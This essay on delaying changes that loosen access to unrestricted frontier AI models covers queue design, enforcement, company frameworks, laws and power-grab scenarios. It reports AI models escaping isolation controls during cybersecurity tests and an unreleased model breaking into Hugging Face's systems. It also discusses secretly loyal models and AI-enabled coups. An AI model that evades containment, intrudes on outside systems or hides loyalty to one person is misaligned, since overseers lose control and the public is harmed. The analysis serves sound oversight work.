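A developer needs a written policy before it can delay changes to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that developers set rules for which staff and which AI systems may use their most advanced internal models, and under what conditions. Access would narrow as models become more capable, and an oversight board would supervise it. The policy should cover AI systems because an agent with access to an unrestricted model could misuse it or let someone else do so.

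Software could sort changes by comparing each person's and AI system's permissions before and after. The table uses the three delay lengths suggested earlier.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Remove a user, require another approver or shorten a period of access | None |
| Let another person, group or AI agent use the unrestricted model | 7 days |
| Require fewer approvers | 7 days |
| Exempt a project from logging or monitoring | 7 days |
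| Allow copies of the model weights in a new place | 30 days |
| Shorten a delay, remove a reader or veto holder, or change how the software sorts changes | 30 days |
| Any change the software can't classify | 30 days |

Two recent proposals for controlling AI systems use similar rules. In *ARC-2* (2026), a system loses permissions automatically when its behaviour drifts, but gains them only after a human review. Sustained good performance makes the system eligible for review but doesn't guarantee more permissions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also delays permissive changes and applies restrictive ones immediately, partly to keep a system from switching back and forth between incompatible rules.

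Each queue entry should contain the exact old and new text, a list of everyone who would gain access, the names of the proposer and approvers, and the time the change takes effect. As in a blockchain queue, it should also include a hash of the new policy and its dependencies, and list who can cancel the change.

The company could keep the queue in storage with a compliance lock and automatically send copies to the readers. Administrators then could not erase an entry or backdate a new one without leaving evidence. AWS's file lock still allows someone to add a newer version of a locked file, so readers would have to check for replacements. Locked storage only preserves the record, so the servers that run the model would still have to reject any policy that has not completed its wait.

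The proposer should be able to withdraw a change, and any two of five veto holders should be able to cancel it. Veto holders should not be able to propose changes, and at least some of them should work outside the proposer's chain of command. If veto holders repeatedly block a change, the company's board could hear appeals.

In an emergency, the company should be able to cut off access without using the queue. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. If the queue goes offline, the old policy should stay in force, because otherwise an attacker could get a change through by disabling the queue. When a policy needs to be loosened urgently, the company could give named people temporary access and alert the same readers immediately.

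### One change from request to effect

A developer may have good reasons to widen access to a dangerous model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic used a version of Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. A request to prepare a similar trial might go as follows:

1. On Tuesday at 10:00, a team leader asks to give four named researchers access to the unrestricted model for 30 days.
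2. The software finds that four people would gain access and assigns a seven-day delay.
3. Two managers approve the request at 14:00. The change enters the queue, the readers receive copies, and the old policy stays in force.
4. On Wednesday morning, a reader notices that the change would also turn off logging for the project. The team leader had copied the text from an old request and didn't need that part.
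5. The team leader withdraws the change and submits a corrected version. After two new approvals, it enters the queue at 16:00 on Wednesday with a new seven-day delay.
6. Both readers examine the new version and confirm by Friday that they have read it.
7. On Monday, one of the researchers leaves the project, and the company immediately blocks that person's access.
8. On the following Wednesday at 16:00, the software checks the hash, the confirmations and the absence of a veto. Three researchers gain access, which ends automatically after 30 days.

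The mistake delayed the trial by just over a day, and the team could have avoided most of the inconvenience by applying a week earlier. But an administrator who controlled the software could have skipped the final check or applied the first version on Tuesday afternoon.

### Who runs the clock

The table compares who might be stopped by four ways of enforcing the delay.

| Enforcement | An engineer who can edit the policy | An administrator of the servers | Executives acting together |
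|---|---|---|---|
| Internal software | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Cloud provider | Yes | Yes, if the model runs only on its servers | Only if the provider refuses to help them |
| Outside key holder | Yes | Yes, while the model is still encrypted | Yes, while the model is still encrypted |
| Contract or law | May deter them | May deter them | May deter them, if somebody outside can prove a breach |

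**Internal software** is the easiest option and would catch most mistakes. The company could put different teams in charge of the queue and the model's servers, so that no single administrator could alter both. It would also have to delay updates to the enforcement software, since an update could remove the check. But executives who manage both teams could order them to bypass the delay.

A **cloud provider** could run the queue and the clock on systems that the developer's staff can't change. Providers can already restrain even a customer's most powerful user with the compliance locks, but those locks prevent deletion, and an AI developer needs one that prevents its staff from granting new access. The provider's administrators would also become insiders, and the provider might not want to refuse a large customer. A company that runs models in its own data centres would have no separate provider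 to do this.

An **outside key holder** could be an auditor or another organization that the developer doesn't control. The developer would encrypt the unrestricted model so that its servers could not load it without the holder's key. Having the servers only check the holder's signature would not be enough, because an administrator could remove the check. The holder would receive each queued change directly, measure the delay on its own clock, and allow the key to be used under the new policy only after the delay.

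Some of the technology for this already exists. AWS lets customers keep encryption keys in a store outside Amazon, and a key becomes unavailable if the customer disconnects the store. But AWS warns that making a key unusable doesn't immediately affect data that a service has already unlocked. Likewise, once the developer's servers have loaded a model, withholding the key doesn't remove the model from their memory. An administrator might then be able to ignore the policy or copy the weights. This method therefore works best for a model the company rarely loads and poorly for one that runs all day.

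The holder could also lose the key, go out of business or refuse a legitimate change. Splitting the key among three organizations so that any two can release it would reduce these risks, although two of them could then collude with the developer.

A **contract or law** can apply to the executives who control every machine, though it can't stop somebody from editing a file. It could require the delay, give an outside body the right to inspect the records, and penalize anyone who bypasses the delay. The records need to be stored where the company can't alter them, or it may be impossible to prove a breach.

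Rosenbacke (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that an AI system is under control only if somebody can notice when something is badly wrong, contest and undo the decision behind it, and shut the system down. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. An outside key holder that depends on the developer's fees may have more to lose by objecting than by staying silent. A contract could change this by making the holder liable for releasing the key early and making it hard for the developer to dismiss the holder for refusing. Rosenbacke sees publication as the first step because one laboratory can do it alone. The contract, an independent body and the law would come later.

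A developer could reasonably use internal software to delay every change and require the outside key only for changes that would allow someone to copy weights or would weaken the delay. Most changes would then not depend on another organization. A contract could require both the software and the key.

### Secrecy and the choice of readers

Blockchain projects can publish their whole queue because their code is already public. An AI developer's queue might reveal which employees can use a dangerous model, where the company stores its weights, and when it plans to turn off a safeguard. Thieves and foreign states could use this information to choose when to attack and whom to bribe or threaten, as the bank robbers did with cashiers.

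**Readers inside the company** can see the details with the least added risk. They know the systems and can ask a colleague what an edit is for. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and a senior manager may be able to replace them or cut off their access. Stix and colleagues note that even staff who use an internal model may not know its dangerous capabilities or the company's plans for it, which readers would need to know to judge what new access would allow.

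A **cleared outside body** would be harder for managers to pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, which are isolated environments for examining sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members see confidential material but take no part in their organization's competitive decisions. A few outside readers could inspect full entries in a clean room and contact the veto holders without taking the details away. Stix and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes cases, government agencies could review information and veto some decisions. A government veto would help against a rogue executive but could be dangerous if officials were part of the plot.

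The outside body needs enough access to do its job. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside safety researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. A developer should specify that outside readers receive every full entry at the same time as internal readers, because outside readers who get a summary on the sixth day will have little time to question it.

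A **public notice without details** could state that the approval rules for an internal model are due to change on a certain date. The public couldn't judge the change, but journalists, legislators and employees outside the project could ask about it. The notice could include a hash of the full entry, so the company couldn't later substitute a different one. The company would have to add a secret random number to the entry before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess likely entries, such as a cut from two approvers to one, and check whether any produced the same hash.

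Even a vague notice could tell an attacker that a safeguard was about to weaken, so the company could publish notices in weekly batches with broad categories, as long as each appeared well before its change took effect. It seems best to give internal and outside readers the full entries and the public only the limited notice. The outside readers could also publicly confirm that they had received every entry, which would make it harder for the company to leave one out.

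### What the delay does not cover

A delay on policy changes does not restrict access that people already have. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), several developers have committed to restricting model-weight access to staff whose jobs require it. Those staff could still misuse their access without changing the policy. Before starting the timelock, a company should therefore review existing permissions and remove those that people no longer need. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced standing privileges (access that people or programs hold all the time) in its research environments.

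Permissions can also expire, so that people have to request them again. Stix and colleagues suggest regular audits and expiring access credentials. The queue could treat each renewal as a new grant, at least for the unrestricted model, so that routine renewals don't make access permanent.

The delay also doesn't cover copies of a model outside the company's control, stolen credentials, or flaws that let somebody bypass the policy. An AI system might bypass it too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models with reduced safeguards got past controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. A delay could have given people time to question the reduced safeguards beforehand, but it could not have contained the models once the tests began.

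Other protections must handle misuse under the current policy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* assumes that a typical frontier developer has measures including limits on how fast data can leave the network, separate network zones and central monitoring for unusual activity. Limits on outgoing data are especially useful for protecting weights because the files are large, so a slow transfer gives staff time to notice.

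## What AI developers and laws now require when safeguards change

Hardly any legal or contractual rule in force in December 2026 requires an AI developer to announce that it is weakening a safeguard before the change takes effect. Most of the relevant rules let the developer make the change first and explain it afterwards. They also apply mainly to published documents, not to the access policy that determines who can use a model.

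AI developers publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, in which they state which dangers they test their models for, which safeguards they will use and who makes the decisions. Outsiders can read these frameworks but not a developer's other rules, so they are more likely to notice a weakened safeguard in a framework than in a configuration file.

### What the companies promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8 lets the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date" and to record the differences in a changelog.

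In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to update the public text before a change took effect, but set no minimum notice period. The new wording lets changes take effect without advance notice. In practice, the public seems to have had none for some time. In Anthropic's public list of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the entries for all seven versions from October 2024 to May 2026 have the same dates as the versions' effective dates.

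A short wait would probably have been practical. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and the closest two were 27 days apart. With a week's notice, each version would have taken effect well before the next one appeared.

Safeguards can change while the policy's text stays the same. Anthropic describes its current safeguards in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It promises either to keep its practices in line with the latest report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later one. Each report covers the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard the day after that date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months, because that report could come out about 30 days later and the next one six months after that.

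GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organization, calls these reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Employees provide some check, because Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 of them and lets staff report possible violations anonymously. Until July 2026, the policy required sharing the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic said it narrowed this requirement because, as the company grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The change is a reasonable security measure, but fewer people can now notice if a published report omits a weakened safeguard.

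OpenAI has two frameworks, one of which, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI presents material updates to a safety committee of its parent foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publishes the changes and its reasons "within 30 days of the update". A weaker rule could therefore apply for most of a month before the public saw it.

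The 30-day promise covers only the legal document. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could weaken one of those voluntary practices without changing the legal document.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards. The framework also includes a rare promise of advance notice. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The promise sets no minimum notice period and covers only this reason for loosening a safeguard.

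Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not promise public notice. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and its "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any new version. Google publishes new versions, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four since May 2024. But the framework would allow Google to use a new version internally for some time before publishing it.

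Google's framework also says that its recommended security levels may change if, for example, other public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. A company could therefore loosen its security because another company's is weak. With advance notice, people could dispute the comparison before the company acted on it.

### The ASL-3 change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard it was about to put into effect for its most capable model. The standard was meant to make the model's weights hard to steal. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any state-compromised insider.

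Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. The timing mattered because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time tied deployment to safeguards, and a narrower standard was easier to meet. If a model's capabilities had passed a certain threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, or with interim measures if it could not implement them immediately.

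Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it, and with little publicity. They also argued that the exclusion could cover many of the company's technical staff, because it depended on who could access systems that handle the weights.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. It gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address:

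- For chemical and biological weapons, the main concern was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions, than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the model did not add much to the risk.
- For automated AI research, the concern was that AI systems might sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

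These reasons are plausible for those two dangers, but they don't apply to a power grab, where the main threat is a few insiders with an unrestricted model. Anthropic takes that threat more seriously in its later policy. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that the whole industry protect against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". However, it does not commit to doing this on its own.

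A seven-day wait would have ended on May 21, a day before the release, so it would not have delayed the release. A 30-day wait would have ended on June 13, so Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard, postpone the release, or rely openly on interim measures.

The new text was public for eight days before the safeguards took effect, but most of the criticism seems to have come after the release. As with the unread blockchain queues, the published change gave little warning because few people were looking for it. Anthropic also didn't announce the change as a proposal that people could still contest, since the new text had already taken effect.

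A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In the old version, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thought being honest about such limits was better than retaining commitments that Anthropic would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so outsiders could comment only after the decision had been made.

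### OpenAI's rewrite of its rules

In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it did not say what the new rules would be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was doing so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and because another model, Astra, may have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

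Most of the measures OpenAI announced at the same time tightened safeguards, so it could sensibly apply them immediately. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its more capable models. The model that broke into Hugging Face had been running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it.

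That cost is also a reason to want notice of later changes to the monitoring. A company that spends a fifth more on computing to monitor its models will be tempted to cut that spending when a competitor gets ahead, and OpenAI could reduce the monitoring much more quietly than it introduced it.

The old framework stayed in use during the rewrite. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to classify Astra as the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured safety arguments before major training runs and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

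OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training takes place without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. If OpenAI later reconnected its training systems, outsiders could cite the November paper and ask why. But they would first have to learn of the change, and describing its safeguards doesn't oblige a company to announce when it changes them.

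### State laws and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI's 30-day promise follows this rule, which also applies to Anthropic and Google regardless of what they promise in their own frameworks.

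Suppose a developer decides on March 1 to require only one approver for access to its model weights, and treats this as a material change to its framework. It can apply the new rule the same day and publish it on March 31. Anyone who planned to misuse the weaker rule would have a month to do so before the public could object.

The law still makes a secret change riskier, because the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The developer therefore can't safely follow a looser rule than the one it has published. But it can avoid the fine by changing the framework first and publishing the change later. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, and the rules about who can access the model weights are an obvious candidate.

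New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it appears to set the same 30-day deadline for publishing a modified framework.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. The office therefore learns of a change much sooner than the Californian public does, and sees the full text, but the change may already be in force. Signatories are also expected to protect against insiders, so the office would have grounds to question a change like Anthropic's in May 2025.

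Legislators could require advance notice with a small amendment to these rules. A developer would have to publish any change that loosens its safeguards, or at least send it to the regulator, a fixed time before the change takes effect. Changes that tighten safeguards could keep the existing deadlines. Most new versions of a framework do both, so companies would have to publish urgent improvements separately to avoid delaying them.

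### OpenAI and the attorneys general

As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed, among other commitments, to tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its corporate governance. California's attorney general negotiated broadly similar protections. Both officials supervise charities in their states, and they had to be satisfied that the nonprofit's mission would survive when OpenAI's business became a more conventional company.

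Corporate governance covers matters such as who appoints the directors and what powers they have. Abolishing the board's safety committee would presumably count as a significant change, but requiring one approver instead of two for an internal model almost certainly would not.

The terms show that a large AI developer can agree to give advance notice to an official with the power to respond. An attorney general can ask questions in private and go to court without the company having to make its security arrangements public. A similar agreement could cover the few most important access rules, such as who may copy model weights.

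### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with the president in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

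Those standards will determine how much notice the accord produces. An auditor who compared the access policy with the previous copy twice a year would find a weakened rule up to six months after it took effect. If the standards required companies to send auditors every change that loosened a safeguard before it took effect, the auditors could act as outside readers of the queue, but someone would still need the power to cancel a change.

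Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would know about the release in advance, but a company can loosen access to a model it never releases. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a change before it took effect. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator but set no binding safety standards.

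### The rules compared

The table shows when each rule would reveal a weakened safeguard, and to whom.

| Rule | What has to change | Notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The policy's text | Before or on the same day | The public |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Safeguards in use, if the change is noteworthy | After, usually in a later report | The public and staff |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The framework's text, if the change is material | After, within 30 days | The public |
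| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Requirements relaxed because of a competitor | Before, with no minimum time | The public |
| Google's framework | The framework's text | None promised | Google's governance bodies |
| SB 53 | A large developer's framework, if the change is material | After, within 30 days | The public |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A large developer's framework, if the change is material | After, apparently within 30 days | The public |
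| EU code of practice | A signatory's framework | After, within five business days | The AI Office |
| OpenAI's terms with Delaware | Significant matters of corporate governance | Before | The attorney general |
| White House accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | None yet | Possibly auditors |
| Bills in Congress | Depends on the final text | None, because they are not law | Possibly federal officials |

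No rule in the table guarantees the public even one day's notice of every weakened safeguard. The promises of advance notice either set no minimum period or cover a narrow set of changes.

### Internal access rules

A framework describes an access policy only in general terms, so a company can loosen the policy greatly without making the framework inaccurate. OpenAI's legal framework lists "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased model weights. If OpenAI required five approvers and cut the number to two, that description would still be accurate, and the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to publish. A cut from two to one would make the description false, but outsiders would learn of it only if the company updated the text or somebody told them.

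In October 2024, Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 in more detail. Staff would get temporary access to model weights after justifying the request and getting another employee's approval. The security team would review changes to Anthropic's infrastructure. But Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, and didn't explain in them who could edit the approval rule or whether an edit would take effect only after a delay.

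Google's framework relies on similar controls, concluding that background checks, access restrictions and other baseline measures are enough to deal with insiders who might misuse its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. If this protection depends heavily on access restrictions, the procedure for changing them is just as important as the restrictions themselves, but the framework doesn't describe it.

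A developer could already have an effective seven-day wait for such edits without disclosing it, since companies have good reasons to keep their security procedures private. Ordinary software practices may also slow some changes. An edit that needs a security team's review may take a day or two, although a cooperative reviewer could approve it in a minute.

Outsiders can't rely on a delay that a company hasn't publicly promised. If executives abolish a secret seven-day wait, they break no public commitment, and outsiders have no reason to expect a warning. Legislators and customers also can't tell whether a company has a secret delay.

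A developer could publish the basic facts about its delay without helping an attacker much. It could state how long a change that loosens a safeguard must wait, how many people can read the queue of pending changes, how many of them work outside the company, and whether anyone can skip the wait. An auditor could then check the statement against the company's records. Under SB 53, a developer that put the delay in its framework and then ignored it would risk a fine. If the developer removed the delay, the law would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

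## Could staff or outsiders stop a power grab in the time gained?

Delaying changes to access rules would probably work best against a lone administrator, less well against a chief executive with the board's support, and least well against a government that can order secrecy.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

People who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall, and employees can quit or talk to reporters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from an AI research organization, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They describe three dangers:

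- Leaders could replace employees, officials or soldiers with AI systems that obey them. For example, managers might train an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, over the objections of staff who want it to refuse unethical ones too.
- AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to hide this loyalty in the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones, including models that run military equipment.
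- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a takeover or break into military systems while everyone else had only weaker models.

A small group can defeat a much larger one if members of the larger group don't know how many others agree with them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that military plotters succeed by making everyone expect them to succeed. One tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. Most may privately oppose the coup but go along with it because they don't want to be alone on the losing side.

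A queue of pending changes could hinder a power grab if objectors can see one another's objections before the deadline and learn that they are not alone. It could also help the plotters, because if a dangerous change waits seven days and nobody objects, its backers can present the silence as consent.

### Which dangers would show up in the queue

The table shows what readers of an access policy's queue might see of each danger, and what they might miss.

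| Danger | What would enter the queue | What could happen without an entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys its leaders | Giving AI agents the access that staff used to have | Training a model to put the leaders' orders first |
| Secretly loyal AI | Exempting a training project from logging or monitoring | Tampering by somebody who already has access to training |
| Exclusive access | Letting an executive use the unrestricted model without monitoring | Leaders keeping their own access while others lose theirs |

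A timelock is most useful against exclusive access. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces the company's legal liability. If the access policy applied to executives, the change they demanded would have to wait in the queue.

However, leaders can also gain exclusive access by taking it away from everyone else. Developers have good reasons to let fewer people use a model as it becomes more dangerous. Each cut narrows access, so it would take effect without delay. Suppose 300 people can use the company's best model, and over a year the company revokes access for 297 of them. The remaining three have exclusive access, although no change that loosened access entered the queue.

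A company could guard against this by requiring that some minimum number of people, from several teams, can always use each model or inspect how others use it. Any change that would reduce the number below that minimum would have to wait. In an emergency the company could still cut everyone off immediately, as long as the cut also applied to executives.

A secret loyalty is much harder to catch. Davidson and his co-authors suggest hashing a model's weights immediately after training and regularly checking the weights against that hash. This would reveal tampering after training, but not during it. A company could also put its model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, behind the same timelock. An edit telling models to obey the chief executive above all others would then have to wait out the delay, but someone who wants to keep a loyalty secret would leave it out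 of the spec.

### An administrator widens their own access

Suppose an administrator adds their own account to the group that can use the unrestricted model. Under the design suggested earlier, the change takes effect after seven days, and readers inside and outside the company can see the administrator's name in the entry. The veto holders can cancel the change before then, and the security team can suspend the account immediately. If everyone misses the entry, the administrator gains access when the delay ends, and the company has to rely on monitoring to notice any misuse.

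The delay should work fairly well here because almost everyone at the company, including executives, wants to keep a rogue administrator from using its best model, and a reader who raises the alarm is unlikely to suffer for it. The administrator's best hope is to attack the software that enforces the delay or to disguise the change. For example, the entry might give access to an AI agent that has a dull name but takes instructions from the administrator. Readers therefore need to know who can instruct each agent on the list.

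### A chief executive acts with the board's consent

If the chief executive asks for the same access, without monitoring, and the board agrees, readers see the same kind of entry, but the internal readers all ultimately work for the person it names. The board, which would normally hear a complaint, has already approved the change. When the delay ends, the change takes effect with every approval the company requires, and there may be no broken rule for a court to examine.

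The veto holders could cancel the request for access, but the board could overrule them on appeal or replace them. If replacing a veto holder requires a 30-day wait, a chief executive could queue the replacements first, then queue the request for access just before the replacements took effect. The plan would take about five weeks.

The chief executive may also have an innocent, or at least plausible, reason for the request. A reader would have to tell the board, on the evidence of a few lines in a queue, that it was wrong to trust its chief executive. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but still expects them to help. Some people would seize power only if they happened to gain the means to do it, and a safeguard can prevent that. It is also harder for a leader to find an excuse to remove a safeguard that takes up little of researchers' time.

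Whether a board would refuse depends partly on who can replace its directors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangement in Anthropic's October filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through their own company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the 50.1% vote.

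This structure prevents the kind of attack that succeeded at Synthetify and Neutron, because no outsider can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market. But it also means outside shareholders who learned of a dangerous change could not outvote the founders. If the founders supported the change, the trust would probably be the strongest remaining check within the company. Choosing directors is a slow way to stop a change that takes effect next week, so the trust would be a much better safeguard if it received the queue directly and could cancel an entry itself.

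The founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. If the trust could veto queued changes, any amendment that weakened the trust should wait at least as long as the changes it could veto.

### A government orders secret access

In the hardest case, a government orders a developer to give an agency unrestricted access to a model and forbids the company to tell anyone who doesn't need to know. Only a few executives, lawyers and engineers may see the order, and they may not be free to put it in the queue. The company could challenge the order in court, possibly behind closed doors. If it loses or doesn't try, the agency gets access on the date in the order, even if the company's waiting period hasn't ended, because a company's own delay doesn't override a lawful order.

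The US government already influences who can use the most capable models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another and split it into restricted tiers. These measures may well have been sensible. But if a government closed a model to everyone else and kept its own access, the public would see only a safety measure.

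A company can refuse a government's demands, but it may be punished for it. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration then cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic filed two lawsuits. Employees of other companies could support Anthropic only because the dispute was public.

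Google accepted a contract for classified work in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's operational decisions, and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Weakening a filter is a loosening change, but presumably few Google employees would be allowed to know about it.

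Some people outside the agency could still see such a request without making it public. Forethought recommends sharing sensitive information about AI projects with legislators from all major parties, among others. If each request for weaker safeguards had to wait seven days while a few legislators with security clearances examined it, the agency could keep the request secret from foreign adversaries and still face some scrutiny. A developer can't impose this on a government, but it can ask for it when negotiating the contract. Legislators could require it by law, but they would also need a quick way to block a request, because a week's notice would be of little help to a committee that couldn't hold a hearing until the following month.

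### How fast people have mobilized

The table compares several occasions on which people tried to reverse or influence a decision by powerful leaders. None of them involved a timelock.

| Event | How fast people acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 17, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter within three days | Altman returned within five days |
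| South Korea's president declares martial law, December 3, 2024 | Parliament voted against it after about two and a half hours | The president gave way after about six hours |
| Letter on military uses of AI, February 2026 | More than 200 signatures by February 26 and nearly 900 by March 10 | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 27, 2026 | More than 600 signatures by the day Google signed its contract | Google signed it anyway |
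| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 28, 2026 | More than 1,000 signatures by the next day | Executives signed too, and the letter asked no company to slow down yet |

#### OpenAI in November 2023

AI staff can organize within a seven-day delay. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that around 500 employees initially signed a letter making that threat, and that almost the whole company had signed by Monday afternoon. CJR, a journalism magazine, notes that Microsoft had meanwhile announced it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president, to run a new research unit. The board had to take seriously a threat to leave from nearly all the company's staff.

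But the staff were supporting a chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. Several executives signed the letter, so people weren't risking their careers by opposing their managers. The board had also announced its decision, so everyone could see what had happened, whereas a dangerous policy change may look like routine administration. The case shows that staff can move quickly when their leaders are on their side, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would act against a leader.

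Altman's dismissal also suggests a danger for veto holders. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the decision last a week. If a popular chief executive asked for unmonitored access and an outside trust cancelled the change, the staff might demand that the trust back down.

#### The open letters of 2026

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the demands that Anthropic had refused. By the evening of February 26, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed the appeal, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signers were a small minority at both. They believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of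 us know where the others stand." Their reasoning resembles Davidson's account of how coups succeed.

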